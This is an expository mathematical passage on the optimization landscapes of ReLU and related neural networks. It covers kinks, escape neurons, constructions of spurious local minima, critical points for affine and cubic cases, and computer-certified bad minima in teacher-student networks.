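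The converse, that flat minima have zero loss, holds for fully connected leaky ReLU networks with generic data. If the loss is constant on a region, all its multilinear forms vanish. A weighted sum of the inputs with nonzero loss in one class must then equal a similar sum over the other classes, with weights built from powers of α. Randomly drawn inputs satisfy none of these finitely many equations, so every example must have zero loss. If such a network cannot fit its data perfectly, all its minima, including the global ones, lie on kinks. For an ordinary ReLU, α = 0, so the equations can hold trivially. In the example, the region where p and q are both negative is flat with hinge loss 2.

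### From linear to leaky ReLU to ReLU

These results show where minima lie but not whether any are bad. To study that question, Laurent and von Brecht analyze Clarke stationary points in the two-class case, gradually making the activation less linear.

| Network | Data | At every Clarke stationary point |
|---|---|---|
| deep linear | any | the loss is globally minimal, or the network's output is constant |
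| leaky ReLU, one hidden layer | linearly separable | the loss is globally minimal, or all outgoing weights are zero |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | linearly separable | every example with nonzero loss is off or at a kink for every neuron with a nonzero outgoing weight |

Linearly separable means that a hyperplane separates the two classes. Suppose a neuron has a nonzero outgoing weight at a Clarke stationary point. Setting the averaged gradient with respect to its incoming weights and bias to zero gives

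The sums Σ c_k x_k over class 1 and class −1 are equal, and so are the sums Σ c_k over the two classes.

Each c_k is nonnegative, and it is positive only if, in some neighbouring region, example k has nonzero loss and the neuron's slope on it is nonzero. If any c_k were positive, dividing by the common sum would give a point that is both a weighted average of one class's inputs and a weighted average of the other's, which is impossible when a hyperplane separates the classes. So every c_k is zero. A leaky neuron never has zero slope, so every example must have zero loss. A ReLU neuron can have zero slope on some examples, and those examples may still have nonzero loss.

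Laurent and von Brecht call an example a dead data point if it activates no neuron in the hidden layer. The hidden layer then outputs zero for that example, and small changes to the weights do not change this. In the one-neuron example, both inputs are dead when p and q are negative. A leaky ReLU removes this flat region and lets the single neuron classify both examples with zero loss, for instance with a = 1, p = 1 and q = −1/α.

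When both classes have equal total weight in the loss, every local minimum of the linear and leaky networks is global. Unequal weights can create a spurious local minimum where the prediction is constant. Suppose class 1 has the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, 1), class −1 has only (0, 0), and each example counts once. Take one leaky neuron with incoming weights (1, 0), hidden bias 5, outgoing weight 0 and output bias 1. It predicts 1 everywhere, for a total loss of 2. The loss at (0, 0) decreases only if the output there falls. For any nearby weights that lower it, the output falls by at least as much at (1, 1) or (−1, 1), so the total loss does not decrease. The point is therefore a local minimum, but it is not global because other weights reach zero loss.

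The ReLU result also fails with three or more classes, where an example can have nonzero loss at a stationary point even though it activates neurons in use. Laurent and von Brecht recover the two-class result by giving each class its own copy of the hidden layers and adding a penalty on the differences between copies. At every Clarke stationary point of the penalized loss, the copies are identical, whatever the strength of the penalty.

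### Why the square loss is different

Inside a region, the network's output f is still multilinear, but the square loss is not, because it squares f. The second derivative of ½(f − y)² with respect to a single weight is (∂f/∂θ)², which is nonnegative. The sum of the Hessian eigenvalues is therefore also nonnegative, which allows minima inside a region. Examples are the global minima with ap = 1 and q < 0, where the loss is smooth but not constant. The same calculation applies to cross-entropy and any other smooth convex loss.

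Positive curvature makes local maxima rare. Wu and colleagues prove that the square loss can have a local maximum only where every hidden neuron outputs zero on every training input. If a neuron outputs a nonzero value on any training input, the loss has positive curvature in that neuron's outgoing weight.

The separability argument also fails for the square loss. The hinge loss only pushes outputs towards their labels, so all the terms from one class have the same sign. The square loss also pulls back outputs that overshoot, so the contributions of active examples can cancel even when their errors are large.

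### Escape neurons

Wu and colleagues instead describe the minima of the square loss by looking at one neuron at a time. They study networks with one hidden layer and no biases, although adding a constant input has the same effect as a hidden bias.

Changing the length of w_i, or changing a_i, never switches the neuron on or off for any example. The loss is therefore smooth in these directions, and at a stationary point both slopes are zero. Kinks matter only when w_i moves in a direction v perpendicular to itself. (If w_i = 0, every direction counts as perpendicular.) Let e_k = f(x_k) − y_k be the error on example k, and define

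s_i(v) = Σ e_k (v·x_k), summed over the examples for which the neuron is on after a tiny step along v.

For a network with one output, the slope of the loss along v is a_i s_i(v), and stationarity requires this slope to be zero or positive for every v. An *escape neuron* is one for which the slope along some v is zero while s_i(v) is not. With one output, this means a_i = 0, so the neuron contributes nothing to the output but could become useful if its incoming weights changed direction.

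Wu and colleagues prove that a stationary point with no escape neuron is a local minimum, and that for one output the converse also holds. Their proof checks directional derivatives up to fourth order. For one output there is a shorter argument. Let each a_i change by b_i, and let w_i move a distance δ_i along v_i, plus any amount along its own direction. For small enough changes, the loss changes by exactly

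Σ_i (a_i + b_i) δ_i s_i(v_i) + ½ Σ_k (change in f(x_k))².

The second sum is never negative. In the first sum, a neuron with a_i ≠ 0 contributes zero or more, because a_i + b_i has the same sign as a_i and a_i s_i(v_i) is zero or positive. A neuron with a_i = 0 contributes nothing unless it is an escape neuron. So without escape neurons, the loss cannot fall. If neuron i is an escape neuron, giving b_i the opposite sign to s_i(v_i) makes the first sum negative and proportional to b_iδ_i, while the second is roughly proportional to b_i². Keeping b_i small compared with δ_i makes the total negative.

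On the boundary p = 0 in the one-neuron example, s = −1 for the direction towards positive p. The neuron is an escape neuron when a = 0 but not when a < 0, which agrees with the types found above. If a neuron is off for every example and no input is at a kink, s is zero in every direction, so the neuron is never an escape neuron.

The formula also shows that any loss-decreasing path from a stationary point must change the weights of at least one escape neuron. Wu and colleagues use this to identify the last plateau of a training run as a local minimum.

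With several outputs, a local minimum can contain an escape neuron, because the slope can be zero through cancellation between outputs. Wu and colleagues expect such minima to be rare but do not prove it, and in narrow networks they are easy to find. The earlier 2×2 example, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and targets (2, 1) and (1, 2), has one when the network is a single ReLU neuron with incoming weights u_1 and outgoing weights 3u_1. The neuron is on for both inputs, so nearby the network behaves like a linear network with bottleneck width 1, and this point is a minimum. Turning the incoming weights towards u_2 has a nonzero first-order effect on the loss through each output, so the neuron counts as an escape neuron, but the two effects cancel and the total slope is zero. The same is true for all data close to these, so the exception does not depend on a coincidence in the data.

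### Second-order descent and its limits

With one output, every saddle has an escape neuron, and changing that neuron's weights lowers the loss at second order. In this respect the saddles resemble strict saddles, the only kind that two-layer linear networks have.

However, the guarantee that gradient descent avoids strict saddles does not carry over to kinks. If the loss curves down in one direction at a smooth saddle, it also curves down in the opposite direction, but at a kink it may not. Wu and colleagues give the example |x| + y|y|, which falls like −y² for negative y but rises like y² for positive y. With a step size below ¼, gradient descent from any start with y > 0 shrinks y towards zero without crossing to the side where the function falls.

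This function is not a network loss, but the one-neuron example has a similar problem. Half of the points near its saddle at a = 0, p = 0, q = −1 have p < 0, where the gradient is zero, so they never move. For p > 0, gradient flow keeps a² − p² constant, so if a starts below −p, the flow reaches p = 0 while a is still negative and stops there at a bad minimum. In total, five eighths of the starting points in a small ball around the saddle end with a loss of 1.

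### Widening a network at a kink

Embedding a network means building a wider one that gives the same outputs on the training data. Earlier we saw that duplicating an active neuron at a smooth local minimum of a one-output ReLU network always gives another local minimum. At a kink, whether it does depends on how the outgoing weight is split between the copies.

Suppose a neuron with outgoing weights a is split into copies that keep its incoming weights and have outgoing weights γ_1a, γ_2a and so on, where the γ's add up to 1. Wu and colleagues also allow the copies' incoming weight vectors to differ in length. If the original neuron has zero slope in every perpendicular direction, any choice of γ's preserves stationarity. If some slope is positive, as can happen at a kink, a negative γ breaks stationarity, and a copy with γ = 0 is an escape neuron.

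| New neurons in a one-output network | Stationary point stays stationary? | Local minimum stays a local minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| off for every example | yes | yes |
| copies, all γ positive | yes | yes |
| copies of a neuron with a positive slope, one γ zero and the rest positive | yes | no |
| copies of a neuron with a positive slope, one γ negative | no | no |
| outgoing weight zero, any incoming weights | only if the sum of errors times the neuron's outputs is zero | only if it is also not an escape neuron |

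For example, we can split the neuron at the bad minimum a = −1, p = 0, q = −1 into one copy with outgoing weight −1 and another with outgoing weight 0. The function is unchanged, but slightly raising the second copy's outgoing weight and its p now lowers the loss. If the outgoing weights are −2 and 1 instead, raising the second copy's p is enough. Widening a network can therefore make it possible to escape a bad minimum that lies on a kink. Wu and colleagues suggest using this in training methods that split neurons to escape a minimum.

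The first row of the table is an earlier result from *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019), which proved that adding neurons that are off for every example turns a minimum into a flat set of minima. Five such neurons in a network with 10 inputs and one output add 55 flat dimensions. The paper also gave conditions under which duplicating a neuron turns a minimum into a saddle. Wu and colleagues show that, for the square loss, these conditions never hold at a minimum without escape neurons, and so never hold at any minimum of a one-output network. In the two-output example, duplicating the neuron does create a saddle, because two active neurons can fit both targets exactly.

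### Where minima lie, and what is open for deeper networks

Under the hinge loss, every minimum outside a flat region lies on a kink. Under the square loss, minima can lie inside a region, but training still often ends at kinks. Yun and colleagues trained ReLU networks on random data 280 times, counting a kink whenever a neuron was within 10⁻⁵ of switching on an example. A single neuron with 10 inputs and 1,000 examples ended at 7.25 kinks on average, out of at most 10 for data in general position. Ten neurons with 1,000 inputs and 10,000 examples ended at about 1,058 kinks. They chose settings in which the loss stayed well above zero. When a network fits its data exactly, every error is zero, which makes every slope zero, and kinks no longer keep the weights from moving.

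Theorists can avoid most kinks by averaging the square loss over a continuous distribution of inputs. With Gaussian inputs, the loss is differentiable wherever all incoming weights are nonzero. Li and colleagues classified the stationary points of two-neuron students in this setting, and their result supports a 2017 conjecture by Yuandong Tian that this loss has no spurious local minima.

For deeper networks, Laurent and von Brecht's theorem on the location of minima still holds, but their description of bad minima through dead data points covers only one hidden layer. Wu and colleagues give formulas for the slopes at any depth but no theory of escape neurons beyond one hidden layer. One difficulty is that the boundaries between regions are no longer flat, because whether a neuron in the second hidden layer is on depends on products of weights from two layers.

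Second-order descent definitely fails. Take a chain of two ReLU neurons with input 1 and target 1, whose loss is

½(1 − w_3 max(0, w_2 max(0, w_1)))².

The origin is a saddle where, as in the linear three-weight example, the loss falls only at third order. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies how gradient flow leaves the origin. While the weights are small, their overall direction changes until it settles on an escape direction, and they then grow rapidly along it. The analysis stops before the network approaches the next saddle.

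## Constructed examples: bad local minima of ReLU networks and exactly solvable targets

The square loss of a deep linear network has no spurious local minima. With ReLU activations, almost every data set produces some, with weights that can be written down explicitly. Zhou and Liang gave an early example with a single ReLU neuron, two outputs and no biases. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have targets (2, 0) and (0, 1), respectively, and the loss includes a factor of ½.

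Inside an activation region, this network behaves like a linear network trained only on the examples for which the neuron is on. The neuron can fit the first target and output zero on the second example, for a loss of ½, or do the reverse, for a loss of 2. Both are local minima because small changes to the weights do not switch the neuron on or off for either example. Where the neuron is off for both examples, the loss is constant at 5/2.

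### Starting from the best linear fit

This is only one data set. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks*, proved that spurious minima exist for almost all data. Their theorem covers the square loss of networks with one hidden layer, biases and a single output, under these conditions:

- no affine function (a linear function plus a constant) fits the data exactly;
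- the inputs are all different;
- the hidden layer has at least two neurons;
- the activation has slope s₊ > 0 for positive inputs and a different slope s₋ ≥ 0 for negative ones, as ReLU and leaky ReLU do.

The first condition is the important one. With d inputs, an affine function has d + 1 coefficients, so it can fit almost any d + 1 examples. Larger data sets almost always satisfy the condition, but the theorem does not apply to typical data with fewer examples than inputs.

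The proof for ReLU begins with the best affine fit, whose prediction on example k is ȳ_k. If c is a constant below all these predictions, then ȳ_k − c is positive for every k. One neuron computes this difference, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the output bias adds c back. The other neurons have positive constant inputs and outgoing weight zero. After any small change to the weights, every neuron is still on for every example, so the network's outputs are still an affine function of the inputs. No affine function has a lower loss, so this is a local minimum. Rescaling the first neuron gives infinitely many more.

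It remains to show that some other weights do better. Yun and colleagues sort the examples by ȳ_k and split them into a low group and a high group. They then use two neurons to compute

max(0, ȳ − β + γ) − max(0, −ȳ + β + γ) + β,

where β lies midway between the groups and γ is small. In the low group only the second neuron is on, and the output is ȳ − γ. In the high group only the first is on, and the output is ȳ + γ. Let R be the sum of the errors ȳ_k − y_k in the low group. The errors of a least-squares fit with a constant term sum to zero, so the high group's errors sum to −R. With n examples and a factor ½ in the loss, the loss changes by

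−2Rγ + ½nγ².

If R is not zero, a small γ with the same sign as R makes this negative. R can be zero for every split only if some predictions are tied. In that case, Yun and colleagues tilt the affine fit slightly to break a tie, then apply the same idea.

### Three examples in one dimension

The inputs are 0, 1 and 2, with targets 0, 0 and 1. The best line is ½x − 1/6. Choosing c = −1 gives the network max(0, ½x + 5/6) − 1, whose neuron has inputs 5/6, 4/3 and 11/6 on the three examples. A second neuron has constant input 1 and outgoing weight 0. The better fit splits the examples between x = 1 and x = 2. The low group's errors are −1/6 and 1/3, so R = 1/6, and the best γ is 1/9.

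| Input | Target | Bad local minimum | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/6 | −5/18 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 2 | 1 | 5/6 | 17/18 |
| Loss | | 1/12 | 7/108 |

The better fit is not optimal either, since max(0, x − 1) has a loss of 0. It serves only to show that the minimum at 1/12 is spurious.

The nonlinearity can be very weak. Suppose the activation h has slope 1 for negative inputs and 1.01 for positive ones. The best line still gives a local minimum with loss 1/12, and two neurons can still fit the data exactly:

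100h(x − 1) − (100/1.01)h(x + 1) + 200.

On the three inputs, the second term equals −100(x + 1), which cancels the linear part of the first term and leaves max(0, x − 1). The bad minimum disappears only when the two slopes are equal and the network is linear.

### Why a nonlinear fit always does better

Explicit constructions like this become harder with more layers or other activations. *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (Christof and Kowalczyk, 2022) replaces them with an argument based on the universal approximation theorem, which implies that a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set.

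For one hidden layer and the square loss, the idea is as follows. One neuron supplies the best affine fit, and another adds s·max(0, w·x + b), with any s, w and b. If the affine fit were globally optimal, the derivative of the loss with respect to s would have to be zero at s = 0, so

Σ_k (ȳ_k − y_k) max(0, w·x_k + b) = 0

for every w and b. But sums of such neurons can match any values on the data. The vector of errors would then be orthogonal to every vector, including itself, so all the errors would be zero and the affine fit would be exact.

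The general theorem covers networks of any depth with one output and at least two neurons in every hidden layer. The activations can be any continuous non-polynomial functions with a non-constant affine piece, and the data can be finite or infinite. The derivative of the loss must be nonzero whenever the prediction differs from the target, and a best affine fit must exist.

Christof and Kowalczyk also show that the set of bad minima has dimension at least p − d − 1 for a network with p parameters and d inputs. The three-point example has p = 7 and d = 1, so the bound is 5. If both neurons are on for all the data, their combined slope must be ½ and the combined constant −1/6. These two equations leave a five-dimensional set of minima, so none of them is isolated.

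ReLU networks have a second, larger family of minima because ReLU also has a constant piece. If all the neurons in one layer are off for all the data, the network outputs the same constant on every data point, and the loss depends only on that constant. This family has dimension at least p − 1 and requires only that the targets are not constant. In the example, it is six-dimensional, and its networks output 1/3 on every data point. Their loss is 1/3, four times the loss at the other minima.

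The loss at a bad local minimum can exceed the global minimum by any amount. Multiplying the targets in the example by 10 multiplies the loss at the bad minima by 100, while the global minimum stays at 0. Christof and Kowalczyk add that a penalty on the weights does not, in general, remove spurious minima. According to *On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems* (2020), making a network with a locally affine activation more expressive also enlarges the set of targets that give it spurious minima.

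### Activations that curve

The bad minima so far all rely on a straight piece of the activation. Yun and colleagues show that curved activations can have bad minima too, using a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons. The training inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and their midpoint (½, ½), with targets 0, 0 and 1. The best affine fit predicts 1/3 at all three points, with a loss of 1/3.

With an output bias, a short argument shows why this fit can be a local minimum. Give each neuron equal weights on the two inputs, so that it receives the same value from all three examples, and set the output bias so that the output is 1/3. The errors are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3, so a small change to the weights changes the loss by

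⅓(f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − 2f(½, ½)) + a sum of squares,

where f is the new output. If the activation curves upwards where a neuron operates and its outgoing weight is positive, the neuron's contribution to the bracket is never negative. The same holds if it curves downwards and the outgoing weight is negative. The targets require a bump at the midpoint, but near these weights, the network can only produce a dip.

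Yun and colleagues prove that networks with sigmoid, tanh, arctan, quadratic and two other smooth or partly smooth activations can fit the data exactly but also have a bad local minimum. With the quadratic activation z², for example, 1 − (x_1 − x_2)² fits all three targets. They acknowledge that their result covers a single data set, not typical data. A network of the same size generates the labels in this data set. Safran and Shamir (2017) studied that setting in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* and found spurious minima for ReLU even with Gaussian inputs.

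### Several outputs and any depth

*Piecewise Linear Activations Substantially Shape the Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks* (He, Wang and Tao, 2020) extends the construction to any depth, several outputs and every piecewise linear activation that is not linear. It keeps the first two conditions on the data, and also requires every hidden layer to be wider than the output layer and the activation to have a kink where the slopes on the two sides do not add up to zero. The absolute value |z| fails the last condition, but the theorem still covers it if the first hidden layer has at least two more neurons than the output layer and each later hidden layer has at least one more.

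Their proof starts with one hidden layer and a two-piece activation. For deeper networks, they choose the weights and biases so that all the data pass through the same linear piece in every layer. They then extend the result to activations with more pieces. The loss can be any continuously differentiable function whose derivative is zero only when the prediction equals the label. Because such a loss has no explicit formula, they use a Taylor expansion instead of calculating −2Rγ + ½nγ².

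He et al. apply the theorem to both cross-entropy and the square loss. The construction needs a best linear model to start from, but with cross-entropy none exists when a linear model separates the classes, because scaling up that model's weights always lowers the loss.

For one hidden layer and a convex loss, He and colleagues also show that every local minimum inside an activation region has the lowest loss in that region. These minima can be disconnected, although the paper states that they form one connected valley. One example has inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, targets 0, 0, 1 and −1, and two ReLU neurons that are both on only for the inputs 2 and 3. Both kinks lie between 1 and 2, and an exact fit requires them to be in different places. No path of minima within the region can therefore reverse the order of the kinks, so the exact fits form at least two separate pieces.

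### Whether training reaches these minima

The constructions prove that bad minima exist, but they do not measure how many starting points lead to them. A bad minimum can also be connected to points of lower loss by a path along which the loss never increases. In the three-point example, the second neuron has outgoing weight zero, so we can change it to max(0, x − 1) while the loss stays at 1/12. Raising its outgoing weight to 1/6 then lowers the loss to 5/72. Gradient descent does not start along this path, because the gradient is zero as long as the second neuron is active on all three examples.

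*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a simple case in which training gets stuck. A single ReLU neuron is trained on two examples whose inputs have a negative inner product. At initialization, it is inactive on the first example and active on the second. Each step that brings its output on the second example closer to the target also makes its pre-activation on the first more negative. If the step size is small enough, the neuron never becomes active on the first example.

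Training can also end near the linear fit. A widely used initialization sets all the biases to zero, so with one input every kink starts at x = 0. If all the training inputs are positive, each neuron is then on for all of them or off for all of them, and the network starts out affine on the data. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, proved that, for a large class of one-dimensional data distributions, gradient descent from such a start finds only a bad local minimum with high probability. The trained network essentially performs linear regression even when the target is nonlinear. Their experiments showed the same behaviour for some distributions with several inputs, and similar behaviour for stochastic gradient descent. These results show that training can reach minima like those in the construction, but not how often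 it does so on ordinary data.

### Affine targets

When the target itself is affine, the best affine fit is exact, and the minima built from it are global. This makes it easier to find out what other bad minima exist. Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2022), in *Landscape Analysis for Shallow Neural Networks*, classify all the critical points for networks with one input, one output, N hidden neurons and biases in both layers. Instead of a finite data set they use the integral of the squared error over an interval. Take the target x on the interval from 0 to 1, for which the loss is

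∫₀¹ (f(x) − x)² dx.

For a target with slope α on an interval of length ℓ, the losses below are multiplied by α²ℓ³. The ReLU and leaky ReLU theorems require the interval to contain no negative numbers.

The loss has no local maxima because it is strictly convex in the output bias. This holds for the square loss of any network with an output bias, whatever its target, activation or depth. In Zhou and Liang's example, which has no biases, every point in the flat region is both a local minimum and a local maximum.

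At every non-global local minimum for ReLU networks, the network's output is the constant ½, the loss is 1/12, and all hidden neurons output zero on the whole interval. A neuron's kink may lie exactly at an endpoint if its outgoing weight has the sign for which activating the neuron would raise the loss. These minima exist at every width and form a single connected set, so none is isolated. The loss is differentiable at all of them and at every saddle, whereas losses on finite data sets often have minima where they are not differentiable.

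Some saddles also have the constant output ½. At the others, the output zigzags around the target, with an even number n of kinks that divide the interval into equal parts. On each part, the output crosses the target at the midpoint, and its slope alternates between 1 − 1/(n + 1) and 1 + 1/(n + 1). With two kinks, the network is

½ + ⅔ max(0, x − ⅓) − ⅔ max(0, ⅔ − x),

with slopes ⅔, 4/3 and ⅔. The loss at a saddle with n kinks is 1/(12(n + 1)⁴), which gives 1/972 for n = 2 and 1/7500 for n = 4. Since n cannot exceed N, wider networks have saddles with lower losses. A low loss therefore does not guarantee that a critical point is a minimum.

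For this target, every local minimum of the leaky ReLU network's loss is global if the slope on the negative side is below some threshold that may depend on N. Cheridito and colleagues expect this to hold for every slope between 0 and 1, but one step of their proof needs a small slope. With slope 0.01, the network at one of the saddles has a single kink at x ≈ 0.91 and a loss of about 0.056. As the slope shrinks to zero, the kink moves to the end of the interval and the loss rises to 1/12, the value at the bad minima of the ReLU network.

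### Quadratic and cubic activations

For the quadratic activation z², Cheridito and colleagues again find no bad minima. If some neuron at a critical point has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, the gradient conditions make the error f(x) − x orthogonal to 1, x and x². The error is a polynomial of degree at most two, so it must be zero. All other critical points have constant output and are saddles. The absence of bad minima depends on the target being affine, since the quadratic activation had a spurious minimum on the data with a bump.

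*Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova, July 2026) classifies the critical points for the cubic activation z³ and finds that bad minima reappear.

| Activation | Output at non-global local minima | Loss there | Losses at saddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ½ | 1/12 | 1/(12(n + 1)⁴) for even n from 0 to N |
| leaky ReLU, small slope | no such minima | | 1/12 and lower values |
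| quadratic | no such minima | | 1/12 |
| cubic | ½ + (28/5)(x − ½)³ | 1/75 | 1/12, 7/300 and, if N ≥ 2, 1/75 |

The difference comes from the number of gradient conditions. Call the point where a neuron's input is zero its pivot. If all the neurons in use share a pivot p, the conditions make the error orthogonal only to 1, (x − p)² and (x − p)³. The error can now have degree three, and three conditions are not enough to make it zero. If the neurons have two different pivots, the conditions cover every polynomial of degree three and the error must vanish. But an exact fit needs at least three pivots, as in

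x = ((x + 1)³ + (x − 1)³ − 2x³)/6,

so no critical point has exactly two.

At the bad minima, every neuron has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, so inactive neurons do not cause these minima. All the pivots are at the midpoint ½, and the output is the best multiple of (x − ½)³ plus a constant. Exactly one neuron contributes a positive coefficient of x³, and any others contribute negative ones. If two neurons have positive coefficients, their pivots can move in opposite directions, which adds a small positive multiple of x − ½ to the output and lowers the loss. The point is then a saddle. With only one positive coefficient, moving the pivots apart in a way that cancels the quadratic terms adds a negative multiple instead and raises the loss.

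Ibragimov and colleagues also prove that a network with activation z^d has a global minimum for a non-constant affine target only if it has at least d hidden neurons. A narrower network can approach zero loss only if its weights grow without limit. A single cubic neuron can do this by computing

(t/3)((1 + x/t)³ − 1) = x + x²/t + x³/(3t²)

for ever larger t. With one or two cubic neurons, every critical point has a loss of at least 1/75. Gradient flow therefore either converges to a point with at least that loss or sends the weights to infinity.

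## Computer-certified minima when one ReLU network learns from another

Every critical point has a formula when the target is affine. If the target is itself a ReLU network, the loss still has an exact formula, but no formula is known for its critical points. Researchers therefore find an approximate bad minimum numerically, then use rigorous error bounds to prove that a true minimum lies nearby.

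### The teacher–student loss

A fixed teacher network with m hidden neurons generates the labels, and a student network with k hidden neurons learns to match it. Both have one hidden layer, no biases and, for now, all outgoing weights fixed at 1. The teacher computes y(x) = Σ max(0, v_j·x), and the student computes f(x) = Σ max(0, w_i·x). The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the loss is ½(f(x) − y(x))² averaged over that distribution rather than over a finite data set. If k ≥ m, the student can copy the teacher, so the global minimum is 0 and any local minimum with positive loss is spurious.

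Expanding the square leaves averages of products of two neurons. If θ is the angle between w and v, both neurons are on only for inputs in a wedge of angle π − θ. Integrating over this wedge gives

g(w, v) = (‖w‖‖v‖/2π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

and the loss is

½ Σ g(w_i, w_j) − Σ g(w_i, v_j) + ½ Σ g(v_i, v_j).

The gradient has a similar formula, but the angles appear in it both inside and outside sines and cosines, and Safran and Shamir thought its zeros might have no formula.

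Much of what follows depends on one function, which Zimmermann and colleagues use (up to a constant factor) to rewrite the loss. For a unit vector u, let r(u) be the average of (f(x) − y(x)) max(0, u·x). This is the slope of the loss when a new neuron grows from zero in the direction u. At a critical point, r is zero in the direction of every student neuron, because changing the neuron's length has no first-order effect. Multiplying out the loss then leaves only the teacher's terms:

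loss = −½ Σ ‖v_j‖ r(v_j/‖v_j‖).

If the loss is positive, r must be negative in the direction of at least one teacher neuron. A student neuron whose weights are all zero could grow in that direction and lower the loss at first order. So at every bad minimum of this loss, each student neuron has at least one nonzero weight.

### From a descent run to a proof

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until the gradient was almost zero but the loss was not. To prove that a local minimum lay nearby, they bounded three quantities: the length of the gradient at that point (at most ε), the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian there (at least λ > 0), and the third derivatives in a surrounding ball (at most B). By Taylor's theorem, moving a distance t in any direction changes the loss by at least

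t(λt/2 − Bt²/6 − ε).

When ε is tiny, this is positive for t slightly above 2ε/λ. The loss is then higher everywhere on a small sphere than at its centre, so the loss over the enclosed ball is lowest at a point strictly inside it, and that point is a local minimum. A bound on how fast the loss can change shows that the loss stays above zero throughout the ball, so the minimum is spurious.

Rounding errors could invalidate such a proof, so they used arithmetic with a guaranteed number of digits. The hardest part was bounding the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue. They computed an eigendecomposition in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, multiplied the factors back together, and rigorously bounded the distance between the product and the true Hessian. By Weyl's inequality, the computed eigenvalues are off by at most this distance.

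Their smallest example has six neurons in each network, and the teacher's neurons are the six coordinate axes.

| Student neurons | Weight on axis 1 | Weight on own axis | Weight on each other axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 | −0.6015 | the same | 0.2245 |
| neurons 2 to 6 | 0.3080 | 0.9867 | −0.0504 |

Five of the six student neurons roughly match five of the six teacher neurons. The sixth student neuron points about 140° away from the sixth teacher neuron. The true minimum lies within 1.12 × 10⁻⁷ of these weights and has a loss of about 0.025, compared with 3.89 for a network that always outputs zero.

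They certified such minima for orthogonal teacher neurons of equal length with k = m from 6 to 20. They also found them with one extra student neuron, for m = 8 and for m from 10 to 19. For smaller networks, descent always seemed to reach the global minimum. The minima remain if the input has more dimensions than the teacher has neurons. They also remain if the teacher changes slightly, because the loss then changes only slightly and is still higher on the sphere than at its centre. In high dimensions, randomly drawn vectors are almost orthogonal and almost equal in length, so nearly all random teachers of these sizes produce bad minima.

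The Hessian at these minima has only positive eigenvalues, so with the outgoing weights fixed they are nondegenerate and isolated.

### Minima that keep part of the teacher's symmetry

The 36 weights in the six-neuron example take only five values. Arjevani and Field explain such patterns by symmetry. Reordering the student's neurons does not change the loss, and neither does permuting the axes when the teacher's neurons lie along them. If we permute the axes and the student's neurons in the same way, an exact copy of the teacher stays the same. The bad minimum stays the same under every such permutation that leaves axis 1 and neuron 1 in place.

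The gradient at a symmetric point has the same symmetry as the point. So one can find critical points with this pattern by solving five equations in five unknowns, however large m is. The width m appears in these equations only as a parameter, so it can take non-integer values, and one can follow a solution continuously from one width to the next. Arjevani and Field write the weights along such a path as power series in 1/√m. In several families with k = m, every weight tends to 1, −1 or 0 as m grows.

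The leading terms also determine the loss. In the family that contains the six-neuron example, neuron 1 tends to the exact opposite of its teacher neuron. Since max(0, z) = ½z + ½|z|, a neuron that points the wrong way still produces the correct |z| part. Only the linear part has the wrong sign, which leaves an error of −x_1. The other neurons compensate by leaning slightly towards axis 1, each with a weight of about 2/m on it. About half of them are on for a typical input, so together they add back about x_1. The error that remains comes from random variation in how many are on. Its square is of order 1/m, and with the best choice of weights the loss is approximately

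(½ − 2/π²)/m ≈ 0.30/m.

This goes to zero as the networks get wider. With a fixed number j of reversed neurons, the same calculation gives about 0.30j/m.

In the family that keeps the teacher's full symmetry, the loss tends to ½ − 1/π ≈ 0.18 as m grows. For large m, each student neuron has a weight close to −1 + 2/m on its own axis and close to 2/m on every other axis. These are approximately the teacher's weights after a half-turn about the direction (1, ..., 1). Each student neuron therefore points nearly opposite to its teacher neuron, and the errors of all m neurons add up to the remaining loss.

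These symmetric families might not include every bad minimum. Arjevani and Field suspect that all nondegenerate bad minima for this teacher have some symmetry, but have not proved it.

### How extra neurons open a way out

Splitting a neuron can turn a minimum into a saddle here, as it can with smooth activations. Split a student neuron of length s into copies of lengths γs and (1 − γ)s, then turn the first through a small angle (1 − γ)t and the second through γt in the opposite direction. To second order, the loss changes by

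½γ(1 − γ) s t² r″,

where r″ is the second derivative of r with respect to the angle in the direction of the turn. If r″ is negative, the split point is a saddle. Unlike on a finite data set, this term is usually nonzero, because averaging over Gaussian inputs spreads the kinks out.

The closed formula for g also gives the sum of r″ over all perpendicular directions. With D inputs, the sum at student neuron i is

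(D/2π)(Σ_j ‖w_j‖ sin ∠(w_i, w_j) − Σ_j ‖v_j‖ sin ∠(w_i, v_j)).

At the six-neuron minimum, this quantity is about −0.23 for the reversed neuron and −0.31 for each of the others. Each neuron must therefore have some direction in which r″ is negative, so splitting any of the six produces a saddle.

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir proved more generally in 2021 that, under a condition on the size of the student's weights, splitting a neuron at a bad minimum gives the Hessian a negative eigenvalue. Arjevani and Field object that this covers only one special way to add a neuron. A wider network can also have bad minima that do not come from splitting a neuron in a narrower one.

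They find that the number of extra neurons needed to remove a family depends on its symmetry:

- With full symmetry, one extra neuron turns the minima into saddles. For large m, the negative eigenvalue tends to ¼ − (1 + √5)/(4π) ≈ −0.0075, repeated m − 1 times, so the downward curvature is very weak.
- With one neuron singled out, bad minima exist for m ≥ 6 when k = m and for m ≥ 8 when k = m + 1. With two extra neurons, there are none.

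Some of the eigenvalues were computed numerically from estimated series coefficients. Adding neurons barely changes the loss at these critical points, so it helps by creating new directions of descent. For a fixed number of neurons and inputs, the conclusions about the Hessian also hold for teachers close to the symmetric one.

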